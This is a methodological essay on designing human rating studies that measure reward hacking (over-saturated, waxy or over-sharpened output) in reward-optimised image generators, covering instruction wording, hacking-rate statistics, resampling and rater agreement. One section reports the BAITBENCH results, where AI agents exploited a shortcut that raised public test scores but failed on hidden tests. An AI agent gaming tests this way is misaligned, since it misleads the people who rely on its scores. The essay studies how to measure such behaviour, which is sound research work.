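The word "artifact" has no settled meaning. Hong and colleagues count a bent tennis racket as an artifact. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) told raters that artifacts were "diffusiony sparkles" or unrendered patches and that "deformed objects do not count". So two studies could both ask which image has the most artifacts and measure almost entirely different things.

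If the instruction lists saturated colour, plastic skin and stripes, every rater checks for the same three things, but they may pass over an image full of grit or feel that they aren't allowed to choose it. If the instruction uses only the word "over-processed", raters can respond to anything that looks wrong, but each has to decide what counts. A photographer, for example, may object to bright lines along edges that other people never notice.

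AI judges provide some evidence that shared lists help. When the judge in the try-on study wrote its own list of errors for each image, the results were erratic. In one group of eight, it found no errors in an image that had left out a dress's long sleeves, two in an image that had them, and 17 in another. The team's method instead pools the errors found across a group and has the judge check every image against the pool. In a small test on 25 groups of eight images, this matched people's top choice 60% of the time, compared with 30% for either overall scores or pass/fail criteria. The test didn't include separate lists without pooling, so we can't tell how much the shared list contributed. People may also be more consistent than the judge was.

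A list of artifacts can also be too long. One set of pass/fail criteria in the same study had 37 items, including 19 general checks for defects such as ghosting, halos and blur. All eight images passed those checks, which raised the scores of images with obvious mistakes in the garment. Human raters don't add up points this way, but a long list of defects that rarely occur would still waste their attention.

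Smoothness and over-sharpening are opposites, so a single term for both is ambiguous. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* uses one score, "texture over-enhancement", for surfaces that look unnaturally rough, smooth or harsh, so a high score can't show whether skin looks gritty or waxy. "Over-processed" has the same weakness. If one candidate is waxy and another is gritty, raters have to decide which is worse, and there may be no right answer. If half of them minded waxiness more and half minded grit more, the two models would get similar hacking rates, and the raters would seem to disagree about what they saw when they only disagreed about how much it mattered.

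*Alchemist* (2025) avoids some of this by asking separate questions. Its professional assessors compared images on complexity (richness of detail) and on fidelity (defects and distortions). An over-sharpened image could win on complexity but lose on fidelity, while a smoothed image might lose on complexity without having an obvious defect. A team that expects both kinds of damage could ask which image looks most unnaturally smooth and then which looks most harshly sharpened. Asking both questions doubles the number of picks and leaves out colour, so it is more useful as a follow-up study than as the main question.

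### Instructions that researchers have used

The most detailed instruction comes from *MIRA*, which used GPT-4o to choose between pairs of images. GPT-4o had to consider the prompt and the reward first, then eight lower-priority criteria, which included avoiding overly vibrant colours and extreme sharpening, keeping relevant textures and not oversimplifying shapes. The eight criteria cover most of the artifacts above.

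However, several of the criteria would be wrong for human raters. One rewards softer, more diffused lighting, which counts against a correct picture of a desert at noon. Another rewards a dynamic composition with "energy and movement", which has nothing to do with processing. A third discourages stylised shapes even when the prompt specifies them. The judge also answered only 1 or 2, so nobody could tell which criterion had decided a comparison.

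*MIRA* asked its human participants a much simpler question: which image they would personally prefer to get for the prompt, given their own balance of faithfulness and aesthetics. For animal prompts with the aesthetic score as the reward, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80.30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 80.00% of the time. The long list apparently made little difference here. But the damage could be obvious, as when DNO's image for a prompt about a fly didn't show one, and wording probably matters more when the damage is subtle.

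Parthasarathy and colleagues split image quality into six attributes and gave each a short definition. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on every attribute and could answer "Not relevant". The definitions separate deformed objects from rendering faults well, since deformities belong under anatomy. They are less useful for over-processing, because colour falls under style and waxy skin has no obvious place except perhaps aesthetics. Raters agreed less about artifacts and style than about the other attributes. The researchers attribute this to frequent "Not relevant" answers, which left fewer ratings to compare.

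Other instructions go wrong by assuming one ideal kind of picture. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which evaluates edited images, uses professional photography as the standard and lowers the score for any noise or blur. That would penalise film grain and shallow focus even when the user asked for them. Annotators for *HPSv3* made a single choice based on fineness of detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, so the extra detail in an over-sharpened image might even have counted in its favour. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) had annotators check for "irregular shapes and textures" before rating quality. With that wording, they could miss waxy skin because it is too regular.

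Hong and colleagues' tuned question handles style better. Their automatic procedure collected images that were misjudged under the original wording, had a language model suggest what was wrong with the wording, and kept the rewrites that performed best. One resulting version names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes the line "Disregard any deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements." An over-processing instruction needs a line like that, but the rest wouldn't transfer well because it doesn't mention saturation, smoothness or sharpening.

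### A draft instruction and its revision

A first attempt might look like this:

> Which image has the most artifacts, such as oversaturated colours, plastic skin or blurry details?

In this wording, "artifacts" may lead raters to pick the image with a malformed hand. "Most" may lead them to count defects, so an image with three faint defects could beat one with a single severe defect. The examples leave out excess contrast, grit and stripes, which favours any model with those problems. Listing "blurry details" penalises shallow focus, and no instruction exempts a watercolour or a neon sign that the user asked for.

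A revised version could be:

> All these images come from the description above. Which one looks the most over-processed, as if someone had edited it too heavily?
>
> Heavy editing can make colours or contrast too strong for the scene, or add harsh edges, gritty specks, stripes or a grid. It can also remove detail, leaving skin or cloth that looks like plastic, surfaces without their normal texture, or areas that look wiped clean. Anything else that makes an image look too heavily edited also counts.
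>
> Judge how strong the effect is, not how many kinds you can find. Do not count a look that is part of the description, or normal blur from camera focus. Ignore missing, extra or deformed objects. If you are unsure, choose the image that comes closest to looking over-processed.

The revision is longer, but raters need to read it in full only once. After that, the screen can show just the question, with the rest one click away. Naming both kinds of damage makes raters less likely to look only for garish images. They still have to decide for themselves how to weigh waxy textures against gritty ones, and what counts as "too strong for the scene" depends on what they think the scene should look like.

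Pictures explain much of this better than words. The *Dual-Grained* instructions pair over-sharpened detail with natural sharpening and cluttered detail with moderate detail, which is a good model for a human study. The training page could show images like these:

| Prompt | What the image shows | Over-processed? |
|---|---|---|
| A market stall at noon | Tomatoes in one flat red, an orange face, pink-tinted pavement | Yes, the colour is too strong |
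| A market stall at sunset | Orange light everywhere, but shading still visible on each tomato | No, the prompt explains the colour |
| An old fisherman | Sharp eyelashes, cheeks without pores or wrinkles | Yes, the skin is too smooth |
| A woman on a busy street | A sharp face with normal skin, shops blurred behind her | No, this is shallow focus |
| A forest path | A pale line around every leaf, specks across the sky | Yes, it is over-sharpened |
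| A frosty window | Fine, uneven crystals on the glass, a plain wall beside it | No, frost has fine detail |
| A boat on a lake | Faint vertical lines running through sky, boat and water | Yes, the stripes cross everything |
| A violinist on stage | Natural skin and cloth, but six fingers on one hand | No, this is a drawing error |

The examples should come from generators outside the study, because raters could otherwise learn to recognise one model's look. Smooth and over-sharpened examples should be about equally severe, so that raters don't think the researchers are looking for one more than the other. Similar pictures can later serve as control images.

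Before the main study, a team can improve the wording by hand, much as Hong and colleagues' procedure did automatically. A few pilot raters work through about 20 trials and say what they looked at in each one. If several of them chose an image for its odd hands or blurred background, the instruction needs another change. The pilot should use different images from the main study and hide the model names, because a team that can see each model's results might choose the wording that suits its own model.

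The test should also record why raters chose an image. *ImageReward* (2023) had annotators tick boxes for problems in each image before they ranked the set. In the over-processing test, raters should see the boxes only after they pick an image. They could tick any that apply: colour or contrast, too smooth or missing texture, too sharp or gritty, stripes or grid, or something else. The answers would show whether two models with the same hacking rate have opposite defects. But from the second trial on, raters will expect the boxes, so the boxes will also act as a list of artifacts to look for.

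The team can measure how much the list matters by giving it to only half the raters, chosen at random. The other half get the same question and the same things to ignore, but write their reason on a blank line, with no example artifacts or boxes. With the 20 raters in the example protocol, each wording gets ten raters and 500 trials. If the models rank in the same order with similar rates, the list had little influence and the team can combine the results. If the order changes, the report should give both sets of rates beside the exact text that each group read.

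## Turning the picks into a hacking rate

Once the raters have answered, a model's hacking rate is the number of times they picked its image divided by the number of trials. For model $m$, with $n_m$ picks in $N$ trials,

$$h_m = \frac{n_m}{N}.$$

Suppose a team tests its base model and three reward-optimised models, A, B and C. For each of 100 prompts, five raters judge the four images, which makes 500 trials.

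| Model | Picks | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 8% |
| A | 60 | 12% |
| B | 290 | 58% |
| C | 110 | 22% |

Each forced-choice trial adds exactly one pick, so the rates sum to 100%. With $k$ candidates, a rater who guesses picks each model with probability $1/k$, which is 25% here. The base model's 8% can't come from reward hacking, because nobody trained that model on the reward. Some of its 40 picks are probably guesses, and in others its image may have looked the most heavily edited.

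The formula assumes that every model appears in every trial. If a team shows only some of its models in each trial, it should divide each model's picks by the number of trials that included that model. The rates then no longer sum to 100%. With six models shown three at a time, guessing would give each model a rate of 33%, for a total of 200%.

### Why every model can score 25%

Raters must pick one image per trial, so the four models' rates always average 25%. That average can't show whether the group as a whole is good or bad. Raters would pick each model about 25% of the time if all four produced clean pictures, and also if all four had been trained for so long that their pictures were equally lurid.

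Data from *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) show that a forced choice can hide how rarely annotators see a problem. Annotators saw one image from a generator before reinforcement learning and one from after it, and said whether either had visible distortion or artifacts. In one set of 300 judgments, they answered "neither" 251 times, named only the earlier model's image 15 times, named only the trained model's 27 times, and named both seven times. If a forced choice had split the "neither" and "both" judgments evenly, the trained model's hacking rate would have been 52%. Yet annotators reported a visible problem in its image in only 34 judgments, or 11%.

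### What happens when one model leaves the test

Suppose the team drops model B, whose pictures are obviously ruined, and repeats the test with the other three. Raters have to give the 290 picks that went to B to something else. The simplest prediction comes from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, under which the ratio of picks between two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. If each model has a positive weight $v$, the probability of picking model $i$ from a set $S$ is

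$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

The pick counts can serve as the weights. Without B, they sum to 210, and C's predicted rate is 110/210.

| Model | Rate with B | Predicted rate without B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 19% |
| A | 12% | 29% |
| B | 58% | not shown |
| C | 22% | 52% |

Model C goes from slightly below chance to far above it, since chance only rises from 25% to 33%, but its images have not changed. A developer could therefore make a model look much better by testing it alongside a terrible one, and comparing rates from studies that used different models tells us little.

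Luce's rule often fails when some of the options resemble each other. If B and C both oversaturate while the other two look natural, most raters who picked B will pick C once B is removed. If they all did, C would reach 400 picks, or 80%. If B instead shared A's waxy skin, its picks could all go to A, and C would stay at 22%. Anyone who picks C from four images should also pick it from three, so the original counts fit any rate for C from 22% to 80%, and the predicted 52% is a guess within that range.

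Pooling different kinds of prompt can also break the rule, even if it holds perfectly for each kind. Suppose the 100 prompts were half portraits and half landscapes:

| Model | Picks on portraits | Picks on landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 30 |
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 220 | 70 |
| C | 10 | 100 |

The totals match the example. Without B, Luce's rule gives C 33% of the picks on portraits and 56% on landscapes. These average to 44%, but the pooled counts gave 52%. The pooled figure is too high because most of B's picks came from the portraits, where C was no worse than the others.

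The other images on the screen can also change how an image looks. Beside a garish picture, a moderately saturated one may seem muted. The safest way to learn how often raters would pick C without B is to run some trials without B. These trials would also show whether Luce's rule holds for this group of models.

### Correcting for guesses

Some of B's 290 picks were probably lucky guesses. A simple correction assumes that in a fraction $d$ of trials raters see that B's image is the most over-processed and always pick it. In the remaining trials they see no difference and choose at random. Then

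$$h = d + \frac{1-d}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{kh - 1}{k - 1}.$$

For B, $d = (4 \times 0.58 - 1)/3 = 0.44$. Raters would have recognised B's image as the worst in 44% of trials, and guesses in the other 56% would have added 14 percentage points, bringing the total to 58%. With only two candidates instead of four, the same 58% would give $d = 0.16$.

The correction assumes that raters who guess pick each model equally often. Random image order prevents a habit of clicking on the left from favouring one model, but it doesn't help if undecided raters tend to click on the brightest picture. The correction also assumes that whenever raters see a difference, they pick B's image. If that were true in the example, the other three models would have received about 70 picks each. They received 40, 60 and 110, so raters apparently thought C's image was the most over-processed in a fair number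 of trials.

A less restrictive version gives every model its own fraction $d_m$ and writes $g$ for the share of trials in which raters guess:

$$h_m = d_m + \frac{g}{k}.$$

There are now more unknowns than rates, but the base model's low rate limits their possible values. Guessing adds $g/4$ to every model's rate, and the base model's rate is only 8%, so $g$ can't be above 32%. If we ignore sampling error, raters recognised B as the worst in 50% to 58% of trials, and C in 14% to 22%. The simple correction underestimated B's rate because it treated many picks of C as failed attempts to find B.

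Neither version accounts for a rater who hesitates and then goes with a faint impression. The simple formula also gives a meaningless negative rate when the picks fall below chance, such as −0.23 for the base model. A report should therefore give the uncorrected rate first, then the corrected rate as an interpretation, with its assumptions stated.

### How far off the rate could be

Another 100 prompts would have given somewhat different rates. If all 500 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

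$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{N}},$$

which is 3.6 points for C's 22%. But five raters looked at the same four images for each prompt. If C's picture of a foggy field came out bright green, several of them probably picked it, and the fifth such answer adds less information than the first.

The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if one rater's pick of C is no guide to whether another rater picks C for the same prompt, and 1 if all five always agree about C. With $m$ answers per prompt, the answers carry as much information as

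$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the 500 answers are worth $500/2.6$, or about 192. Every margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.6}$, about 1.6.

| Model | Rate | Margin if answers were independent | Margin with $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | ±2.4 | ±3.8 |
| A | 12% | ±2.8 | ±4.6 |
| B | 58% | ±4.3 | ±7.0 |
| C | 22% | ±3.6 | ±5.9 |

Accounting for the correlation between answers can change a conclusion. Model A's rate is 4 points above the base model's. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on that difference is 3.9 points, so a team could just barely conclude that training made A look more processed. With the correlation included, the margin is 6.3 points, and the team can't distinguish A from the base model. C's rate is 10 points above A's, which still exceeds the margin of 8.1 points for that difference.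 These margins allow for the fact that each pick goes to only one model.

Mao and colleagues count their 100 questions with three experts each as 300 data points. With the same correlation of 0.4, those would be equivalent to about 167 independent answers. Spreading the answers over more prompts reduces this loss. With 250 prompts and two raters each, the 500 answers in the example would be equivalent to 357 independent ones. Using one rater for each of 500 prompts would avoid the loss entirely, but the team could not measure how well raters agree.

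Answers from the same rater are related too. Someone who hates gritty skies may pick C again and again. Suppose 20 raters did 25 trials each, and the correlation between one rater's answers on different prompts was 0.05. The denominator for C becomes $1 + 4 \times 0.4 + 24 \times 0.05 = 3.8$, so the 500 answers carry as much information as about 132 independent ones, and the margin on C's rate reaches 7.1 points. Even a small correlation widens the margin this much because each rater gives so many answers.

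### Resampling by prompt and by rater

In practice a team doesn't need to estimate these correlations to get an interval. It can use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For prompts it works like this:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up two or three times and others not at all.
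2. Take all five answers for every drawn prompt, counting them twice if the prompt came up twice, and calculate the four hacking rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the rates for C is its confidence interval.

The program must keep the five answers together, because drawing 500 single answers would treat them as independent and give the narrow margins again. To measure how much the result depends on who took part, the program draws raters instead and keeps all of each rater's trials.

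*Dual-Scale Condition-Shift Editing for Robust Real-World Image Demoiréing* (2026) resampled both people and images for a test much like the worked example. The paper is about removing moiré, the wavy interference patterns in photographs of screens. Thirty-one people each judged 18 sets of seven restored images, for 558 trials in all, and picked the best image in each set. The new method got 398 picks for overall quality, or 71.3%, where guessing would give 14.3%. The 95% interval was 65.1% to 76.9% when the researchers resampled people and 66.3% to 76.2% when they resampled images. Treating all the answers as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 67.5% to 75.1%.

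Each of those two analyses leaves out the other's source of variation. A rough way to combine their margins is to add the squares, subtract the square of the margin for independent answers, which would otherwise be counted twice, and take the square root. This gives about ±6.7 points, nearly double the ±3.8 for independent answers.

A program can also resample both at once. It draws prompts and raters separately, then weights each answer by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) resampled photographs and raters this way to test its photo-retouching model. The intervals were wide even with 157 raters and 9,253 answers. Raters preferred ATune's edits to those of GPT-6 Astra in 54.3% of votes, with an interval of 50.3% to 58.3%. Treating the votes as independent would have given an interval of about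 52.5% to 56.1%, making the narrow lead look more secure than it was.

Resampling can't show variation that is absent from the collected answers. Han and colleagues had one annotator, so resampling their raters would give the same person every time. With ten raters, resampling works but tends to give intervals that are too narrow. It also fails for a model that nobody picked, since every resample gives that model a rate of 0%. A rough upper limit in that case is 3 divided by the effective number of answers, or about 1.6% for 192 effective answers.

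### One verdict per prompt

Some teams combine the raters' answers before counting. They assign each prompt to the model with the most picks, and a model's hacking rate is then the share of prompts assigned to it. This step can change the rates a lot.

Suppose every prompt in the example had the same odds, 8%, 12%, 58% and 22%, and the five raters chose independently. Splitting ties evenly, the expected shares would be:

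| Model | Share of picks | Share of prompts won |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 3% |
| A | 12% | 5% |
| B | 58% | 77% |
| C | 22% | 15% |

Voting exaggerates the lead of whichever model is ahead, because a model with 58% support usually beats three weaker rivals. The effect grows with the number of raters. But if the five raters always agreed, voting would change nothing, and B would win 58% of the prompts. A rate based on voting therefore depends on both how often a model looks worst and how much the raters agree.

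Voting also needs a rule for ties. With five raters and four models, two models would get two picks each on about 19% of the prompts in this calculation. Leaving those prompts out removes the cases where raters found the choice hard. The share of individual picks is the better main result. If a team also reports the result from voting, it should use the number of prompts as the sample size.

### Adding a "none" answer

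Adding a "none" option lets the test distinguish a group of four clean models from a group of four ruined ones. Raters might choose "none" in 90% of trials for the clean group and 5% for the ruined group. Within each group, the models' rates then sum to less than 100%, and the remainder is the share of trials in which raters saw no problem.

How often people use such an option depends heavily on the images and the question. In *Dual-Scale Condition-Shift Editing for Robust Real-World Image Demoiréing*, 3.9% of the answers on overall quality were "difficult to distinguish" or "no clear best". In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, 87.3% of the answers in one set of judgments and 83.7% in the other were "neither".

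The treatment of these answers hardly matters when they are rare. Goyal and colleagues left out their ties, which were 9.8% of answers, and found that counting each as half a vote for both sides would move no result by more than 0.8 points. With mostly "neither" answers, the treatment determines the result. In the set of 300 judgments described earlier, annotators named the trained model alone 27 times and the earlier model alone 15 times:

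| Treatment of "neither" and "both" | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 64% |
| Split them evenly | 52% |
| Keep them in the total, with no pick for either model | 9% |

All three figures are arithmetically correct, so anyone reporting a rate needs to state which one they used and give the raw counts. For the over-processing test, it is usually best to keep "none" answers in the total, because leaving them out brings back the problem that the option was meant to solve.

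The yes/no question after a forced pick gives only a range for how often a model's images look over-processed. If raters picked C's image in 110 of 500 trials and answered yes in 22 of those, they found it over-processed in at least 4.4% of trials. Nobody asked them about C's image in the 390 trials where they picked another model's, so the true share could be as high as 82.4%.

### Control images as fixed points

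A team can also add a control with a known amount of processing, such as the base model's picture with the saturation raised by, say, 30%, as a fifth candidate. Raters will pick the control almost every time if the four models are clean, and hardly ever if the models' images are much more over-processed than the control. With five images, the chance rate falls to 20%, so the team shouldn't mix these trials with the main ones.

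A series of controls gives a more useful number, because it doesn't depend on whether model B was in the study. The team edits the base model's image to add 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% saturation, then shows raters model C's image next to one of these versions at a time. If raters split evenly at 30%, C's images look about as over-processed as base images with 30% more saturation.

People can judge at least some visual properties on a scale like this. In *ScoreDial* (2026), a generator made pictures at five requested levels of a property, and raters scored them without knowing the level. The requested level explained about 67% of the variation in average ratings of how slip-resistant a tyre looked, and 79% for how translucent a bar of soap looked. Over-processing is harder to put on one scale. A saturation series suits a model with garish colours, but a rater comparing an orange face with a waxy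 one is weighing two different faults, so the team would need a separate series for smoothing.

### Asking for the least processed image too

Each trial can give more information if raters pick the most over-processed image and then the least, a method called best–worst scaling. With four images, the second pick raises the number of pairs whose order is known from three to five out of six. With three images, the two picks give the complete order.

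The usual score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of trials. Suppose the raters in the example had also named the least processed image:

| Model | Most over-processed | Least over-processed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 260 | −44% |
| A | 60 | 170 | −22% |
| B | 290 | 10 | +56% |
| C | 110 | 60 | +10% |

The hacking rates couldn't separate the base model from A, because raters rarely picked either one as the worst. The new column separates them clearly, because raters called the base model's image the least processed much more often than A's. A's training may have made many of its images look slightly more processed.

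A report should still give both columns. A model with 200 picks in each scores zero, the same as a model with none in either, although its pictures are far less consistent. Raters may also pick flat, grey images as "least over-processed", although flatness and greyness can be faults too. The scores always sum to zero, so they can't show whether all four models are clean or all four are badly over-processed.

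### Putting the models on one scale

If raters see two images at a time, or if different trials contain different models, simple shares are hard to compare. A Bradley–Terry model handles this by giving every image generator a strength $s$, here meaning how over-processed its pictures tend to look. The probability that a rater picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

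This is Luce's rule for two options, with $v = e^s$. A program finds the strengths that make the observed picks most likely.

If Luce's rule holds in the worked example, the strengths follow directly from the picks. Setting the base model at 0 puts A at 0.41, C at 1.01 and B at 1.98, where a higher number is worse. The rule then predicts that raters would pick C as more over-processed than the base model in 73% of direct comparisons. On the Elo scale, which uses the same formula in different units, C would be about 176 points above the base model, which again means worse.

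The Plackett–Luce model extends this approach to trials with three or more images by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The probability of a complete order is the chance of picking the first image from the whole set, times the chance of picking the second from those left, and so on. In the GDRO study, Wang and colleagues used this formula to train a generator on ranked images, but it works just as well for analysing raters' rankings.

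Splitting each four-image pick into three separate wins would turn 500 trials into 1,500 comparisons. The estimated strengths would be reasonable, but any interval that treated those comparisons as independent would be far too narrow. To compute the intervals, the program should resample whole prompts and raters and refit the strengths each time.

Bradley–Terry also has the weaknesses of Luce's rule. It assumes that one number, a strength, is enough to describe each image generator. But raters might pick a waxy image over a saturated one, the saturated one over a gritty one, and the gritty one over the waxy one, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle. Adding the same amount to every strength also changes none of the predictions, so the strengths can't show whether the whole group is clean or over-processed. Including a control image with a known amount of processing in the trials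 fixes this second problem.

### Hacking rates in agent benchmarks

Research on AI agents also uses the term "reward-hacking rate", but for a different quantity. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks containing a shortcut that raised the public test score but didn't work on a hidden test set. Two AI judges decided whether each run had exploited the shortcut. An agent's reward-hacking rate is the share of its runs judged to contain a hack, averaged over the two judges.

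In BAITBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. The overall rate was 57.1%. The seven rates can add up to about 399% because each run gets its own verdict. All seven agents could have scored zero, and adding an eighth wouldn't change the others' rates. If the judges had instead picked the worst cheat from each group of seven runs, the average rate would have been 14.3% however much the agents cheated. B's 58% in the image example doesn't mean that 58% of B's images are hacked, even though it is close to BAITBENCH's 57.1%.

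An absolute rate still depends on choices about what to count. Kimi K2.5's rate rises from 20.8% to 46.8% if runs with no logged experiments are excluded. Excluding the task whose data contained no real pattern raises the overall rate from 57.1% to 77.5%. Prasad and colleagues could at least compare the judges' verdicts with the drop in score on the hidden test. There is no equivalent hidden score for how natural a generated image looks, so people have to judge this.

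An absolute rate requires raters to judge each image separately. *SREdit* (2026) used both forced choices and separate judgments. On most questions, its 20 participants had to choose between two edited versions, but they marked visible misalignment as present or absent for each version, so they could mark it in both or neither.

In *Prominence-Aware Artifact Detection and Dataset for Image Super-Resolution* (2025), 30 people viewed each enlarged image beside the original, with a suspect region highlighted, and said whether that region contained a distorted object or texture. The image's score was the share who said yes. For an over-processing study, a team could average these shares over all of a model's images, or count the images that more than half the raters flagged. The two methods can give very different results. If 40% of raters flagged each image, the average would be 40%, but the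 count would be zero.

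## Checking that raters see the artifacts and agree

If three models each get a hacking rate of 33%, their images may be equally clean, or one model may be smoothing every face without the raters noticing on their laptops. To tell these cases apart, a team has to test its raters on images whose degree of processing it already knows, and check how often the raters agree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

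### Finding the step at which raters notice

The saturation series that puts models on a scale can also test the raters. Here each rater sees one of the edited copies beside the untouched original and picks the one that looks more over-processed. Someone who sees no difference will pick the edited copy half the time. Suppose 20 raters each judge four pairs at every step:

| Extra saturation | Picks of the edited copy | Share |
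|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 of 80 | 53% |
| 10% | 49 of 80 | 61% |
| 20% | 62 of 80 | 78% |
| 30% | 75 of 80 | 94% |
| 40% | 79 of 80 | 99% |

A common threshold is 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. These raters reach it at about 18% extra saturation. If a reward-optimised model adds only 10%, most of them will miss it, so a low hacking rate for that model is weak evidence that its colours are normal.

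In the separate smoothing series, the filter should flatten texture but keep outlines crisp, since plain blur looks like a focus error. The team should also publish the software and settings, as a 20% setting in one editor may not match 20% in another.

Many people like slightly stronger colour, so a rater may notice the difference in the 20% copy and still not find it over-processed. Asking "Which image has stronger colours?" about some of the pairs shows whether this is happening. Raters who answer that correctly but split evenly on the over-processing question should stay in the study, because removing them would leave only people with strict taste.

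The rule for excluding raters should therefore use only the plain questions about colour and smoothness at the strongest steps. With eight such pairs and a pass mark of seven, a rater who guesses has a 3.5% chance of passing, and one who is right 95% of the time has a 94% chance. Four pairs per step are far too few to calculate a separate threshold for each person.

Each rater should also see a few ordinary trials again later in the session, with the images reshuffled at random. Five repeats per rater would add 100 trials to the example protocol. A rater who guesses or always clicks on the left will pick the same image again a third of the time. Only the first answer should count towards the hacking rate.

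### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of trials in which two raters pick the same image. It is easy to understand, but it can be high for an uninteresting reason. Suppose raters X and Y both judge the same 100 trials:

| | Y picks base | Y picks A | Y picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X picks base | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| X picks A | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| X picks B | 3 | 5 | 62 | 70 |
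| Total | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |

They agree in 4 + 12 + 62 = 78 trials, or 78%. But each of them picks B 70% of the time, so they would both pick B in 49% of trials even if their answers were unrelated. Adding 4% for model A and 1% for the base model gives a chance agreement of 54%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.78 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.52.$$

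Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If X and Y had each picked every model a third of the time, the same 78% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.67.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when raters pick the same model in nearly every trial. Suppose two raters both pick B in 95% of trials, pick one other model in the rest, and agree 92% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, and kappa is only 0.16, although both raters plainly think B looks the worst. A report should give the percentage agreement, kappa and the table of counts.

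With five raters per prompt, the team can average agreement over pairs of raters. In a four-to-one split, for example, six of the ten pairs agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects that average for chance in a similar way.

Low agreement can have causes other than bad raters, and the control images help to identify them. If raters agree almost perfectly on strong controls but hardly at all on the main trials, they can see heavy processing, and the models' images are probably too similar to separate. The images may also be over-processed in different ways, with one waxy and another gritty. If raters agree poorly on the controls too, that suggests a problem with the raters, their screens or the instructions.

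### What one set of labellers agreed on

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports an unusually full set of checks on human labels. The study compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained with Flow-GRPO to draw the right objects, counts, colours and positions. The goal is to find how many images someone would need to generate with the base model to match one image from the trained model. Three people made 6,371 labels. For most images, they marked short statements such as "the laptop is green" as true or false, and an image was correct only if every statement was true. They judged whether the image matched the prompt, which is easier to settle than whether it looks over-processed.

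| Whose labels | Kappa | Images with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 2 against Labeller 3, in three separate checks | 0.95, 0.94 and 0.98 | 98 of 100, 130 of 133 and 122 of 123 |
| Labeller 1 against Labeller 2, on an early set of prompts | 0.84 | 93 of 100 |
| Labeller 1 against their own labels from the day before | 0.90 | 96 of 100 |
| Labeller 1 against their own labels from three and a half days before | 0.91 | 96 of 100 |
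| Labeller 1 against Labeller 2, on prompts that only one model could draw | 0.68 | 361 of 407 |

Labeller 1 changed four of 100 labels after one day and four of a different 100 after three and a half days. The longer gap didn't lead to more changes, so Labeller 1 probably wasn't relying on memory of the first answers.

Labellers 1 and 2 disagreed on 46 of the 407 images. In 44 of these, Labeller 1 rejected the image and Labeller 2 accepted it. Random slips would have gone in both directions about equally often, so Labeller 1 was clearly stricter. Kappa doesn't reveal this, because it treats a disagreement the same way whichever rater rejected the image. Only Labeller 1 rejected 21 of the 127 images from the trained model (17%), compared with 23 of the 280 from the base model (8%), so the difference in strictness affected the trained model more.

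Most of the disputes were about colour. For example, Labeller 1 had accepted some cut watermelons as pink and rejected others. The three labellers then received written rules, one of which says that shades from pink to light red count as pink for cut fruit. When they labelled the disputed images again, Labellers 1 and 2 agreed on 396 of 408 images, with a kappa of 0.92. As Bhatnagar points out, this isn't an independent result, because the labellers knew that people had disagreed about these images. The main finding hardly changed. Only the trained model could draw 20 of the prompts, both before and after the rules, while the number that only the base model could draw rose from three to five.

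An over-processing study can avoid the second problem by using pilot images to settle its rules and new images to measure agreement. A forced choice also removes much of the effect of strictness, since strict and tolerant raters each pick one image. Strictness still matters in the yes/no follow-up, where the team should count the disagreements in each direction. Raters will probably agree less than they did in this study, because no simple rule defines when skin is too smooth.

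### When raters can recognise a model

The labellers didn't know which model had made an image. To test whether they could tell anyway, Bhatnagar showed Labeller 1 another 48 images, half from each model, and asked which model had made each one. Labeller 1 got 20 right, compared with the 24 expected by chance. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 29% to 56%, so Labeller 1 could not have recognised many of the images.

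However, only one rater took the test, and the other two made nearly all the labels in the main comparisons. Training also hadn't changed the look of the model's images much. The reward was based on objects and colours rather than beauty, and both models scored about 5.4 out of 10 on an automatic aesthetic measure. A model with a more obvious change, such as turning every lawn neon green, would be much easier to recognise.

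Hiding names doesn't help much against a look like that, because after ten trials raters can recognize the model as "the green one." An author who rates the images will know which picture came from the rival method and may judge it more harshly. A rater with no stake in the result may also start picking the green one out of habit, even when another model's image looks worse.

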